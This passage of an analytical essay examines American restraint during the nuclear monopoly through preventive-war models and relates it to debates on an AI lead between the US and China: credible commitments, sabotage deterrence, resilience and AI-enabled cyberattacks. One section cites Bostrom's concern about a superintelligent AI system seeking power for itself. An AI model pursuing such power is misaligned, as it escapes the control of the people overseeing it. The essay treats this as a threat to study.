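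## Theories of why the United States held back

American planners knew too little about the Soviet atomic programme to target it, but they knew that their own lead would end one day. The theory of preventive war explains why a state in that position might attack while it is still ahead. Political scientists can use it to ask how good the American chances had to be before a war made sense, and how much of American restraint remains to be explained by morality, budgets or contentment.

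### The commitment problem

War is destructive, so two states that agree on who would probably win should both prefer to divide whatever they are disputing without fighting. One reason they sometimes fight anyway, James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that a rising state cannot bind itself. It may promise generous terms today, but no higher authority will stop it from demanding more once it is stronger. The leading state may then attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it never expects the rival to attack. In 1914, for example, Russia could have promised not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans, but everyone would have known that a stronger Russia could ignore the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the same problem to advanced AI.

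A simple version of Fearon's model has only two dates, now and later. Everything in dispute is worth 1 in each period, and the winner of a war keeps all of it for good. The model needs four numbers:

- p1 is the leader's chance of winning a war now.
- p2 is its chance of winning later, after the rival has grown stronger.
- d is what a war would cost the leader in every period afterwards.
- r is the weight the leader puts on the next period compared with this one. If r is 0.9, the present counts for a tenth of the total and the whole future for nine tenths.

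War now pays if

p1 − d > (1 − r) + r(p2 − d)

The left side is the value of fighting now, and the right side is the best the leader can hope for from peace. In the present period, the rival can concede at most everything, which is worth 1 and is weighted by 1 − r. After that, the rival is stronger and will concede only enough to stop the leader from fighting, which is p2 − d.

Suppose r is 0.9 and p2 is 0.5. A leader with a 60 per cent chance of winning now gets 0.6 − d from war and 0.55 − 0.9d from peace, so war is better for any d below 0.5. A leader with a 55 per cent chance gets 0.55 − d from war, which is worse than peace for any d above zero.

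The first result is surprising because a state with a 60 per cent chance of winning would accept the permanent loss of almost half of what it was fighting for. This happens because d is on both sides of the formula. Fearon lets the rising state make the later offers, and the rising state takes advantage of the leader's wish to avoid a war, so the leader loses d in later periods whether it fights or not.

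In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) has the declining state make the offers instead, so it keeps whatever is saved by avoiding war. He also measures the damage from war as the share of the prize that the fighting destroys. With the same chances of winning, war is worthwhile in his version only if it destroys less than about 5 per cent of the prize. In the 55 per cent case, war is still never worthwhile.

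For a very patient leader, Powell's condition is roughly that the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the prize that would survive a war, must exceed the share destroyed. If a war would destroy 30 per cent of the prize, the condition holds only if the leader's chance of winning is about to fall by more than 43 percentage points.

Powell's version suits the American case better than Fearon's original model because the United States still had far more bombs than the Soviet Union after 1949 and did not have to accept whatever terms Stalin offered. Fearon's original model also treats the harm from war as a one-time loss, which looks trivial to a patient state beside an endless future. Powell criticises another of Fearon's models for the same assumption. The occupation of western Europe and the ruin of Soviet cities would have done lasting harm.

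### Doubts about winning, and reasons to wait

A president could lose his motive for a preventive war without expecting defeat. Suppose he gave the bombers an even chance of getting through, and put his chance of winning at 70 per cent if they did and 40 per cent if they did not. His overall chance would be 55 per cent, the figure at which war is never worth fighting in the example. In 1949 the Joint Chiefs had still not agreed on how many bombers would get through.

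Doubts about atomic bombing also narrow the gap between p1 and p2. If bombs cannot decide a war, a monopoly gives the leader less of an advantage, so the leader loses less when it ends. The Harmon committee's conclusion that bombing would not defeat the Soviet Union was therefore an argument against hurrying as well as against fighting.

But these doubts do not always remove the motive. The 55 per cent result assumes that the rival concedes everything in dispute while it is still weak, and Stalin conceded very little. If the leader expects to get only 0.7 of the prize in the present period, a 55 per cent chance of winning favours war in Fearon's version for any d below 0.3.

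Timing probably mattered more during the monopoly. Suppose the leader's chance of winning will stay at 60 per cent for one more period and d is 0.1. War now is worth 0.5, but a period of peace followed by war is worth 0.55. Waiting is better as long as the odds are not getting worse, and the American odds improved from 1946 to 1949 as the stockpile grew. On this theory, a leader who thought the Soviet bomb was years away should have waited.

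Both models also assume that winning a war solves the winner's problem permanently. Blackwell's review, *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, reports Quester's judgement that a preventive war would have been "much less than the once-and-for-all solution" to nuclear weapons. The United States would have had to keep the Soviet Union, and eventually other countries, from trying to build them afterwards. A victory that had to be enforced indefinitely would be worth less, so the leader would need better odds to justify a war.

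### A programme the Americans could not see

Fearon and Powell assume that both sides can see the shift in power coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to invest in weapons, which a government can try to hide. If the leading state can see the investment, it can deter the rival by threatening war. If it cannot, the rival may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and present it as a fait accompli. Because the leading state knows this, it may attack without conclusive evidence.

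Stalin built the bomb in secret, roughly as this theory predicts. The United States did not act as predicted, since it neither threatened war to stop the programme nor attacked on suspicion. American officials thought they had time, and they knew too little about the Soviet plants to limit an attack to a small raid on a suspicious building.

Overestimating a threat was also more dangerous after 1945 than during the war. In *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies*, a discussion of American atomic intelligence, Rovner observes that overestimating the German bomb project did the United States little harm while the two countries were already at war. Missing a real German bomb could have been disastrous. After 1945 the United States was at peace, and acting on a false alarm would have started a war.

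Uncertainty about Soviet aims may also have encouraged restraint. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether its rival's goals conflict with its own. By opposing the rival in limited ways, the declining state can make it less worthwhile for a hostile rival to pretend to be friendly, so cooperation becomes a believable sign of good intentions. Preventive war is rational in the model only if the declining state already knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible. The model could describe 1945 and early 1946, when Stimson and Byrnes disagreed about whether to trust Moscow, but it cannot explain restraint in 1950, when the officials who wrote NSC 68 had no doubt that the Soviet government was hostile.

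### Budgets and an exposed Europe

Demobilisation and the shortage of bombs are enough to explain why there was no war in 1946 or 1947. *Historical Trends on Preemption* objects that this leaves open why Truman did not put more money into the Manhattan Project. But whatever the reason, the shortage still limited what he could do in those years.

Military weakness alone cannot explain why the United States held back throughout the period. If it could, war should have become more likely after 1950, because the stockpile roughly quadrupled by 1953 and the Korean War ended the tight budgets. Officials did talk about preventive war more often, but neither Truman nor Eisenhower started one.

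Rearmament may have created a new motive for war. Powell describes how peace can also fail when a state can deter its rival only by paying for large forces indefinitely. The state may decide that a war to remove the rival would be cheaper. He cites a 1953 letter to Dulles in which Eisenhower feared that the cost of staying ahead would drive the country to war or into "some form of dictatorial government". This pressure was slight in the 1940s, when Truman was holding military spending down. This explanation fits the increase in talk of war after 1950, but it does not explain why Eisenhower decided against war.

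Europe's vulnerability lasted much longer than the American shortage of bombs. Holloway notes that the Joint Chiefs approved the war plan Offtackle in December 1949 and that it remained in force for two years. Its planners assumed that the Western allies would be too weak to hold western Europe and would have to fall back on Britain and North Africa, much as in 1942. The American stockpile more than doubled over those two years, yet they still expected to lose western Europe. Western armies later grew, but so did the number of Soviet bombs that could hit the region. The theory that fear for Europe held the United States back therefore predicts restraint throughout 1945 to 1954, which is what happened.

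### The norm against starting wars

Quester, as Blackwell summarises him, argues that the United States held back because a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. *Historical Trends on Preemption* reaches nearly the same conclusion by elimination, finding that surprise at the Soviet test, the small arsenal, demobilisation and doubts about bombing each explain only part of American restraint. The study comes from the University of Maryland, where Quester taught, and its argument is so close to his that the two do not count as independent support.

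Ruling out explanations one by one is a weak method here, because several partial explanations can together account for the restraint. The study's replies are also uneven. It answers the claim that bombing could not force a surrender by pointing out that Japan had surrendered. But Japan had already lost most of its navy and was cut off by sea from its overseas empire, while the Red Army was the strongest land force in Europe.

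Silverstone (2007) gives the most developed version of the moral explanation in *Preventive War and American Democracy*. He argues that for decades after 1945 Americans shared a norm against preventive war, and that this norm decisively restrained their government. Truman expressed the norm when he called preventive wars "weapons of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States" (quoted in *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War*).

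Silverstone's explanation, a norm against preventive war, correctly predicts that the United States would not start one in either period. It also predicts that officials would be as reluctant to discuss one in 1953 as in 1947, but they were not. Eisenhower raised the idea himself, so the norm did not make preventive war unthinkable even for the president. This weakens a reply Silverstone could make, that a norm matters when a president decides rather than when his advisers talk.

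The norm against starting a war still allows a country to answer an attack. By the end of 1950 Chinese troops were fighting Americans in Korea, so Truman could have dropped atomic bombs on China without violating the norm, at least in the eyes of many Americans. He did not, so something else was also restraining him.

Later history also counts against the idea that democracy itself restrained the United States. Silverstone finds that the norm against preventive war had disappeared by the early 1990s, when the Clinton administration considered attacking North Korea. In an earlier paper, Silverstone called the 2003 invasion of Iraq the first preventive war fought by a democracy. The United States was a democracy in 1947 and in 2003, so its form of government cannot explain the difference.

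A change in beliefs may explain why the United States held back from preventive war against the Soviet Union but invaded Iraq in 2003. *Historical Trends on Preemption* stresses that Americans of the 1940s remembered Pearl Harbor and saw themselves as people who fought only when attacked. That memory would have faded by 2003. But Iraq was also much weaker than the Soviet Union, and American forces could expect to defeat it quickly. Americans may have found preventive war more acceptable because it had become easier to win.

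### The nuclear taboo

A taboo on nuclear weapons differs from a norm against starting wars because it would rule out an atomic attack even in a war the other side had begun, while still permitting a preventive war with conventional weapons. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, who did most to develop the idea, argues that the taboo emerged gradually after Hiroshima and was only beginning to influence American leaders during the Korean War.

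If she is right, the taboo can explain little about US restraint during the monopoly. American war plans depended on atomic bombing, and in September 1948 Truman assured his generals that he would order it if necessary. The taboo better explains Korea, where Truman refrained from using the bomb against an enemy that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, although its Soviet ally could.

A weaker habit of non-use may have begun earlier. *Containing the Atom* argues that Paul Nitze, usually remembered as a hawk, helped establish a tradition of not using nuclear weapons from the first days of the Cold War. Officials can follow such a tradition out of caution, without believing that every use would be wrong. Nitze's record in 1950 fits this description because NSC 68 rejected a surprise attack but called for the United States to strike first if a Soviet attack was imminent.

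### A satisfied power and the missing ultimatum

In Powell's model, a state is dissatisfied if it expects fighting to leave it with more than it already has. By this definition, the United States was a satisfied power in 1945. It had the world's strongest economy, friendly governments in western Europe and a reliable majority at the United Nations. *Rethinking the Bomb* adds that it faced almost no danger of conquest, even without nuclear weapons.

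Satisfaction with the status quo explains why the United States did not go to war over Romania or Bulgaria, but it does not explain well why the United States did not launch a preventive war against the Soviet Union. States usually fight preventive wars to keep what they have, and the more a state likes its present position, the more it stands to lose when a rival catches up. A satisfied state will stay at peace only if it also expects a tolerable future. George Kennan gave Americans a reason to expect one by arguing that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler. *Historical Trends on Preemption* counts this view among the reasons why advocates of preventive war never got a serious hearing.

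The same study examines why the United States proposed the Baruch Plan when it could have imposed it. Washington could have threatened to destroy one Soviet city after another until Stalin handed over his atomic industry, as it had threatened Japan in August 1945. A country content with its position had every reason to want the plan in force, so American satisfaction with the status quo does not explain this restraint well.

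Commitment theories suggest a better explanation for why the United States did not use an ultimatum to stop the Soviet bomb program. Stalin could have agreed to stop and then continued in secret, so the United States would have needed inspectors throughout the Soviet Union, with the power to stay. He might well have resisted that as fiercely as an invasion. The threat would also have been credible only if carrying it out was better for the United States than backing down, and until at least 1949 American planners doubted that it was. Stalin did not know how few bombs the United States had, so a bluff might still have worked. But if he had called it, Truman would have had to choose between a humiliating retreat and a war he was not ready for.

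Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes prevent an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Stalin could have done this by accepting the Baruch Plan, but he refused. His refusal is some evidence that he did not expect the United States to attack, which agrees with what he was telling Gomułka in private.

### How the predictions compare

| Explanation | Prediction for 1945 to 1949 | Prediction for 1950 to 1954 | Result |
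|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting power | Wait while the arsenal grows | Growing temptation to attack | Right about the talk; right about peace only if war looked costly |
| Few bombs and tight budgets | No war | Restraint fades | Fails after about 1952 |
| Cost of deterring the rival | Little pressure for war | Growing pressure for war | Right about the talk only |
| Danger to Europe | No war | No war | Fits both periods |
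| Norm against starting wars | No war and little talk of it | The same | Wrong about the talk, and cannot explain restraint towards China |
| Nuclear taboo | Little effect | More reluctance to use the bomb in any war | Fits Korea but not the 1940s |
| Satisfaction | No war to change borders | Weaker restraint after communist gains in Asia | Does not explain the lack of a preventive war |

The shifting-power theory explains US restraint better if leaders can change p2, their chances in a later war. *Rethinking the Bomb* describes how the United States worked to keep far more deliverable weapons than anyone else for about fifteen years after losing its monopoly. Truman began this effort when he decided to increase bomb production and develop the hydrogen bomb. As long as American leaders believed they could stay well ahead by building, their chances in a later war did not have to fall very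 far, and they had less reason to fight an early one. Eisenhower's letter shows what happened when a president began to doubt that the country could afford to keep building.

Historians cannot separate most of these explanations for the monopoly years, because weakness, confidence that there was time, and the norm against starting wars would all have led to the same inaction. The United States continued to hold back after 1950 as its arsenal grew, so a shortage of bombs cannot be the complete explanation. But the Soviet ability to retaliate was growing too, so those later years do not show whether moral aversion or fear of the consequences restrained the United States.

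The closest thing to a clean test of the moral explanation came in 1952, when the American nuclear lead was still large but the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have enough bombs for a crippling attack within a few years. If moral aversion was ever the main restraint on Truman, it was probably then. But western Europe was still in danger and much of the American army was in Korea, so a president with no moral objection could also have decided to wait.

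## What writers on AI conclude from the episode

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect one state to gain a much larger lead than the United States had in 1945. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this expectation the dominance doctrine. Its supporters think AI systems will eventually do most AI research themselves, so a small lead will keep growing until its holder can disable a rival's forces with little loss to itself. The leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could secure the outcomes it wanted and keep that position indefinitely. For people who expect this, the nuclear monopoly is the closest available precedent, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that perhaps only nuclear weapons have given a comparable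 military advantage.

### Does American restraint earn trust?

The optimistic argument circulates mainly as a quotation from Elon Musk. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he said that after the Second World War the United States "could have basically taken over the world" without losing soldiers, but helped to rebuild Europe and Japan. He was talking about war and China, and drew no conclusion about AI. An X user called Dustin drew one in May 2026, in a post that a blogger reprinted as *The Most Powerful Thing America Ever Did Wasn’t Building the Bomb*. Dustin expected AI to give a handful of people more power than the nuclear monopoly did, and asked whether readers would rather that power went to a country that conquered when it could or one that rebuilt. The blogger conceded that past performance guarantees nothing, but thought it "the way to bet" when there is no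 other data.

Musk's premise is wrong. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, and its 1948 war plan began with a retreat from Germany. It did rebuild Germany and Japan, but both had already surrendered and were under occupation. In an AI race, China would be in the position of the Soviet Union, which the United States treated much less generously. The United States kept adding to its arsenal during the talks on international control and tried to buy up the world's uranium. One of the blog's readers also objected that the United States rebuilt its former enemies because it needed allies against communism.

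Simple arithmetic shows how good the blogger's bet is. Suppose an observer in 1945 saw a 50 per cent chance that the United States was restrained and would never exploit its lead, and a 50 per cent chance that it was aggressive. If an aggressive United States would certainly have attacked, four years without an attack would prove that it was restrained. But suppose an aggressive United States would also have held back with probability q, because it had too few bombs or thought it had plenty of time. The chance that it was restrained is then 1/(1 + q), which is 77 per cent if q is 0.3 but only 53 per cent if q is 0.9. q was probably high for an attack until at least 1948. It was lower for an open ultimatum, which needed fewer bombs, so the lack of an ultimatum is the better reason for trust.

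In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls American self-restraint a striking feature of the late 1940s. He does not expect the United States to show such restraint again, and says that today's leaders show far less of it than Truman's administration did. Readers may disagree about today's leaders, but he is right that a country's record depends partly on who was in office.

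### Could four years have been enough?

Other writers doubt that there was much of an advantage to exploit. In one online debate about AI, a participant proposed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would be decisive, though a two-year lead probably would not. Sceptics replied that the United States had a four-year lead and could not have used it, because it had few bombs and the new jet fighters could have shot down its slow bombers. American leaders also did not know the lead would last four years, so they could not have planned around it.

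A defender of the original claim answered that these figures come from a country that had already decided not to exploit its lead. If the United States had decided to exploit it when its troops met the Red Army in Germany, the defender argued, it would have kept its factories on a wartime footing, maintained its bombs properly and fought for control of the air first. It would only have had to make the Soviet Union surrender, not destroy it, and on this view a dozen working bombs on Moscow and the main centres of war production would have been enough.

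This reply is right that the size of the arsenal was partly a choice, but a dozen bombs would probably not have forced a surrender. The Harmon committee expected the Soviet Union to fight on even after 133 bombs. The defender's best argument is that the Soviet state might have collapsed once Moscow was destroyed, which the CIA thought possible.

Another participant asked how the United States, after a victory, would have stopped Britain, China and India from building bombs. The defender replied that American inspectors could have gone anywhere. The questioner doubted that they would have known where to look, because in 1968 the CIA was still saying that Israel might start a weapons programme, about two years after Israel had apparently built a bomb.

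Another participant thought the United States did have a decisive advantage, but that killing millions of people without the excuse of self-defence was politically unacceptable. If so, whether a lead is decisive depends partly on what its holder is willing to do, and a less horrible weapon could be more tempting to use. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine adaptation of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, explores this possibility through a hypothetical state that could disarm every other country without killing anyone or damaging anything.

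Bostrom's larger concern is an AI system that seeks power for itself. According to Dialogue Review, states rarely gamble everything on an even chance of doubling it, their leaders have to worry about internal revolts, and a nuclear attack causes enormous human suffering and financial loss. A superintelligent system might have little aversion to risk and no internal factions. The article's history is unreliable, since it has Stalin counting the votes of the Warsaw Pact in 1946, nine years before the pact existed. But the restraints it lists were real in the 1940s. American planners expected to lose western Europe, and Truman's officials fought over who should hold the bombs. A government could also lose some of these restraints if AI let it win with few deaths and at little expense, and replaced the officials who might have objected.

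### Why a stronger state's promises are hard to believe

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not abuse an overwhelming AI lead. They use "restraint" to mean deciding not to threaten other countries' survival, or "trample" them, even if AI made it easy. They recommend restraint for the United States' own benefit, because a rival that expects to be trampled may start a war to prevent it. They do not discuss the nuclear monopoly, but two problems they describe explain why Truman's record would do little to reassure a rival.

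They call one of these the power shift problem. How a state behaves while other countries can still hurt it reveals little about what it would do once they could not. Truman had to consider the Red Army, his allies and the cost of a long war, whereas a president with a decisive AI lead might not have to consider any foreign power. Incentives can also weaken. A fine that would hurt the United States today might be trivial after AI had made it many times richer.

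The type shift problem is that a government's aims can change. New people take office, and those already in office may want more once they can get it. Soon after the monopoly ended, for example, Eisenhower considered preventive war more openly than Truman had.

Patell and Guest use a simple game to show why a government can't prove its good intentions with an expensive gesture if the money is gone whatever it does next (a sunk cost). Suppose that dominating its rival would be worth 10 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one. Unless the rival sees a convincing gesture, it launches a preventive war, which lowers the payoff of either type of United States by 4.

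- A restrained United States would pay at most 4 for the gesture, since fighting would cost it no more than that.
- An aggressive one would pay up to 14, because it would avoid a war that costs 4 and go on to gain 10.

An aggressive government can make any gesture that a restrained one would, and has more reason to. This would apply to much of the US conduct that Musk admires. Stalin could have interpreted American spending on rebuilding Europe as kindness or as preparation for aggression, and he could not have told which from the amount spent.

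A penalty that the United States faced only if it broke its promise would work better. If the penalty for trampling a rival were greater than 10, even an aggressive government would hold back, and a restrained one would never incur it. Patell and Guest consider several ways to create such a penalty or to remove the ability to attack. The 1940s had rough equivalents of each.

| Commitment | Version for AI | Nearest case in the 1940s |
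|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: breaking the promise becomes costly | Public pledges, and a larger role for Congress before any first strike | The promise to get Britain's consent before using the bomb, which Washington bargained away in 1948 |
| Escrow: the state forfeits property if it breaks the promise | AI chips in a foreign country, which Americans use remotely and the host can seize | The plan to spread international atomic plants among countries, each of which could seize those on its soil |
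| Foreclosure guarantee: the state gives up the ability to attack | AI systems that lack dangerous abilities or refuse to use them | Bush and Groves's idea of storing new bomb material as metal bars, open to inspection |

Tying hands is the easiest of these to arrange and probably the weakest. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Foreign governments usually punish broken promises by withholding cooperation later, but a state with a decisive lead might no longer need it. Even an ally can be unable to enforce a promise, as when Britain needed American money too badly to insist on its right of consent.

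Escrow gives the other side something to hold, but it is hard to decide how much is enough and when to return it, and to stop a much stronger United States from taking it back by force. Leaving chips abroad permanently would avoid the question of when to return them, and the United States could still use them every day. The host could also destroy them as soon as an attack began, so an aggressor would have to strike the host at the same time as its intended victim.

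A foreclosure guarantee would be the most reassuring if anyone could make it work, but developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. Rivals would have to check the known systems and satisfy themselves that there were no secret ones, much as American officials in 1946 wanted proof that the Soviet Union had no hidden plants. Even a harmless system might invent something that others could turn into a weapon, or help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept the more drastic measures today.

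By their argument, doubts about American intentions can also lead to war. Suppose the rival would lose 40 if it were dominated and 4 if it fought a preventive war. It should attack if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 10 per cent. A small risk that a friendly government will turn aggressive could therefore be enough to make it attack, unless the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough to restrain the aggressive government too.

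But uncertainty can also keep the peace. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them. If Beijing put these chances at 50, 50 and 20 per cent, the risk of domination would be only 5 per cent, and war would not be worthwhile. A modest promise of restraint might be enough to keep the risk below 10 per cent, and it would not have to last for ever if Beijing expected to catch up.

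### Sabotage or resilience

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states will sabotage any project that might give one country a monopoly on superintelligence, by secretly disrupting AI training or physically damaging the facilities. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and hope it will deter states from trying for a monopoly. In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them".

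The political scientist Michael Mazarr rejects Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that spies could report on a rival's progress reliably enough to justify a war, especially since there is no obvious point at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence before its rivals noticed could prevent their attack, so the threat might encourage racing. He also objects that peace in the Cold War depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on a constant threat to strike first.

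The nuclear monopoly supports Mazarr's doubts about intelligence, since American officials misjudged when the Soviet Union would get the bomb and could not locate enough of the Soviet programme to target it. Soviet spies did better, but Stalin used what they learned to copy the American bomb. The monopoly therefore provides no example of a state deterring a rival's programme by threatening sabotage.

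Mazarr's own strategy has four parts:

- The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would show restraint in using new capabilities.
- The United States would improve its intelligence on AI progress and on accidents and misuse.
- It would keep investing so that it did not fall far behind.
- It would make its AI facilities and the rest of society harder to cripple, by dispersing and protecting data centres, strengthening cybersecurity and preparing for disasters.

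He considers the last of these the most important, because he admits there is too little trust for promises to solve the problem. He also assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that nobody gets a sudden chance to dominate. The history of the bomb gives this assumption some support, since the first test was a sudden success but the US took four years to turn that success into 170 weapons. If AI gave its owner usable military power within weeks, the strategy would offer much less protection.

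Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. They want the United States to strengthen its AI industry against attack and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whether or not it wins the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. They do not propose slowing AI development.

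Stalin relied on his army and air defences while his scientists built a bomb, showing that a weaker state can survive a rival's monopoly without surrendering or attacking first. His methods worked partly because the American arsenal was so small, so his example is less encouraging for a state whose rival has a truly decisive lead.

### A Baruch Plan for AI?

Some scholars want to revive the idea of international control, which governments failed to agree on in 1946. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including several on the Baruch Plan. Critics of such comparisons object that AI is not a single kind of weapon and is much harder to detect. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ. It can supply precise terms for describing a rivalry, show why a nuclear policy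 would fail for AI, or make an ambitious proposal easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of studying the nuclear case, but it is not evidence that any particular proposal would work.

In Hatz's account, Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) are the clearest advocates of international control of AI. They revive the idea behind the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and argue that AI may require control as far-reaching as the report proposed, although states would lose some sovereignty. Zaidi and Dafoe are more cautious, but they think the years from 1944 to 1951 show that a frightening technology can briefly make radical ideas respectable. Leaders seriously discussed international ownership of an industry, an idea they would normally have dismissed.

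Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and they warn that rivals will not think an AI agreement is fair if it locks in one country's lead. This is good advice for anyone drafting a treaty, but the plan's failure does not show that a fairer offer would succeed, since Stalin probably would have refused any terms that left him without a bomb.

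Soviet spies got through the security at Los Alamos, so the philosopher Toby Ord expects important AI ideas to leak too, leaving rival teams close behind the leader. He therefore rejects plans to put off most AI safety work until just before powerful systems arrive, because the leader would have little time for it.

Aschenbrenner's proposed deal is closer to Baruch's than to the one Emery-Xu and colleagues want. Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying that the United States should wait until it is clearly going to win, then offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for limits on the technology's spread. He thinks China would accept because it would know it could not win.

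That differs from 1946, when Stalin believed he could catch up. But under Aschenbrenner's plan, China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country it could no longer resist, which is the problem Patell and Guest describe. The worst time to make the offer might also be just before the American lead became decisive, when China had most to fear and could still do something about it.

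### The monopoly or the Cuban crisis?

Opponents of an AI race tend to look at what happened after 1949. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) grants that the bomb gave the United States unparalleled influence, but argues that the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than ever before. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of disaster at between one in three and even. The warning about arms races is sound, but even the bomb's initial benefit to the United States is doubtful. Once Stalin had ordered his crash programme, American restraint was unlikely to prevent a race.

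Ferguson prefers a parallel with the late 1950s and early 1960s. He compares the leading AI companies to the American Mafia families then fighting over the drug trade, and the United States and China to the nuclear powers before the Cuban missile crisis. He wants the companies to stop releasing ever more powerful models to the public, and the two governments to negotiate limits on AI, as Washington and Moscow later did on nuclear weapons.

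Ferguson also compares the present to the nuclear monopoly, though he calls the analogy imperfect. When he was writing, China lacked the AI systems that the United States had for finding software flaws, and he fears that Beijing might act before Washington can use them. It could, for example, claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports as a step towards controlling the island's chip factories. Stalin did nothing comparable during the monopoly, although his army could probably have overrun western Europe. But Stalin did not expect an American attack, and Ferguson argues that Xi Jinping might expect one.

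Ferguson disagrees with Boudreaux and colleagues about when a weaker power will negotiate. He admits that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, but thinks China should discuss them now because it is behind and vulnerable. Boudreaux and colleagues point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They doubt there will be a broad AI agreement until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean. The history of the nuclear monopoly is evidence for their view, since Stalin was behind and vulnerable in 1946 and still chose to build his own bomb. China might choose differently if it thought it could not catch up, but it would then have to rely on American restraint.

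## Where advanced AI differs from the bomb of 1945

The further ahead the United States is in AI, the more China would have to rely on American restraint. In December 2026 the best American models are a few months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and the American lead in chips will probably last for years. Neither lead is a monopoly, because China has capable models of its own. If the lead grew much larger, the 1940s would be a closer precedent. Several of the conditions that may have held Truman back would then be weaker, although rivals now have nuclear weapons.

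### The size of the American lead

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far they lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first matched their scores. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores sooner with private models, so the true gap could be longer or shorter. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

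The gap in computing power is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite photographs of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit. The world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put the total computing power of Huawei's chip output at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. China is building power stations quickly, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, say this could narrow the AI gap, but electricity is of limited use without chips.

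These measurements are compatible because a company with far less hardware than its rival can train a model nearly as good but cannot run as many copies at once. The American advantage is therefore greater in quantity than in quality. The reverse was true in 1946, when the United States had the world's only working bombs but no more than nine of them.

### The human cost of using a lead

Any large atomic attack in the late 1940s would have killed huge numbers of civilians. A government with a large lead in AI might be able to put heavy pressure on a rival while killing few people or none. It could break into the computers that run banks, ports or power stations, or cut the rival off from technology it needs.

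AI is already making computer break-ins cheaper. In October 2026, a report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described how GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000, before users had received the fixes. Breaking into a browser is much less than coercing a state, but the leading companies have better tools than GLM-5.3, which Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds is about half a year behind the best closed models at hacking.

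An atomic attack in 1948 required a plutonium plant, modified bombers, trained assembly teams and foreign airfields. A cyberattack requires none of these, and the attacker can start small and stop at any time. In Powell's model of preventive war, fighting is worthwhile only if it destroys little of what the two sides are fighting over. An atomic war over Europe would have destroyed a great deal, while shutting down a rival's electricity for a week might destroy very little, although people would still die in hospitals and unheated homes.

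Cyberattacks are also easier to deny. Everyone would have known who sent a B-29 over Moscow, but an intruder can work through computers in other countries, use the same tools as criminals, and make the damage look like an accident. The victim then has to decide whether to retaliate on weak evidence, perhaps against the wrong country.

Secret cyberattacks are better suited to weakening a rival than to coercing it, because deniability is much less useful for making threats. To compel a rival, a government has to say who it is and what it wants, and if it also describes the planned attack, the rival can repair the weakness. Secret attacks could also mislead anyone judging the leader's restraint, since a country that quietly sabotaged its rivals for years might look like one that had left them alone.

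### Economic pressure

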